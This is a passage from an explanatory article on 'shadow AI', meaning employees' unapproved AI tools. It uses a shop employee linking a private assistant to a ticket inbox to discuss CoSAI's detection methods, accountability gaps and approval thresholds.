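None of these arrangements covers an assistant the company doesn't know about. Suppose a support employee at the shop connects a private AI account to the ticket inbox to draft replies faster. The assistant can read everything the employee can, including customers' addresses. It isn't in the register, its logs belong to an outside company, and IT can't switch it off along with the others.

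Security teams call the use of AI tools without the organization's approval shadow AI. CoSAI attributes it to gaps between security teams, business units and vendors, where no single group watches for it. CoSAI's description doesn't include figures on how common shadow AI is.

CoSAI suggests looking for network traffic to AI services and tracking subscriptions that departments pay for. These methods would miss an employee who uses a free account on a private phone. IT can also review which outside applications have permission to access company accounts. This review would reveal the connection to the ticket inbox.

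The frameworks are least helpful on who should do this. CoSAI makes "End User/Organization" accountable for detecting shadow AI, but that label covers both the employee who connected the assistant and the employer who is looking for it. It makes the AI service's provider accountable for governing data in outside AI tools. That may work when the company has a contract with the provider, but a provider that has sold a private subscription to one employee doesn't know the employer's data rules. In most companies, IT is the natural owner for detection because it already manages connectors and network access.

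How a company responds when it discovers an unapproved assistant affects how many employees admit to using one. If IT only blocks the assistant, the employee still has too many tickets and may look for another tool that is harder to detect. CoSAI recommends defining the point at which a tool needs formal approval, based on how much people use it, how sensitive the data is and how much the business depends on it. At the shop, the private assistant would need formal approval immediately because it reads customers' addresses. IT should disconnect it the same day, and the product manager should find out whether the approved assistant could draft the replies instead.
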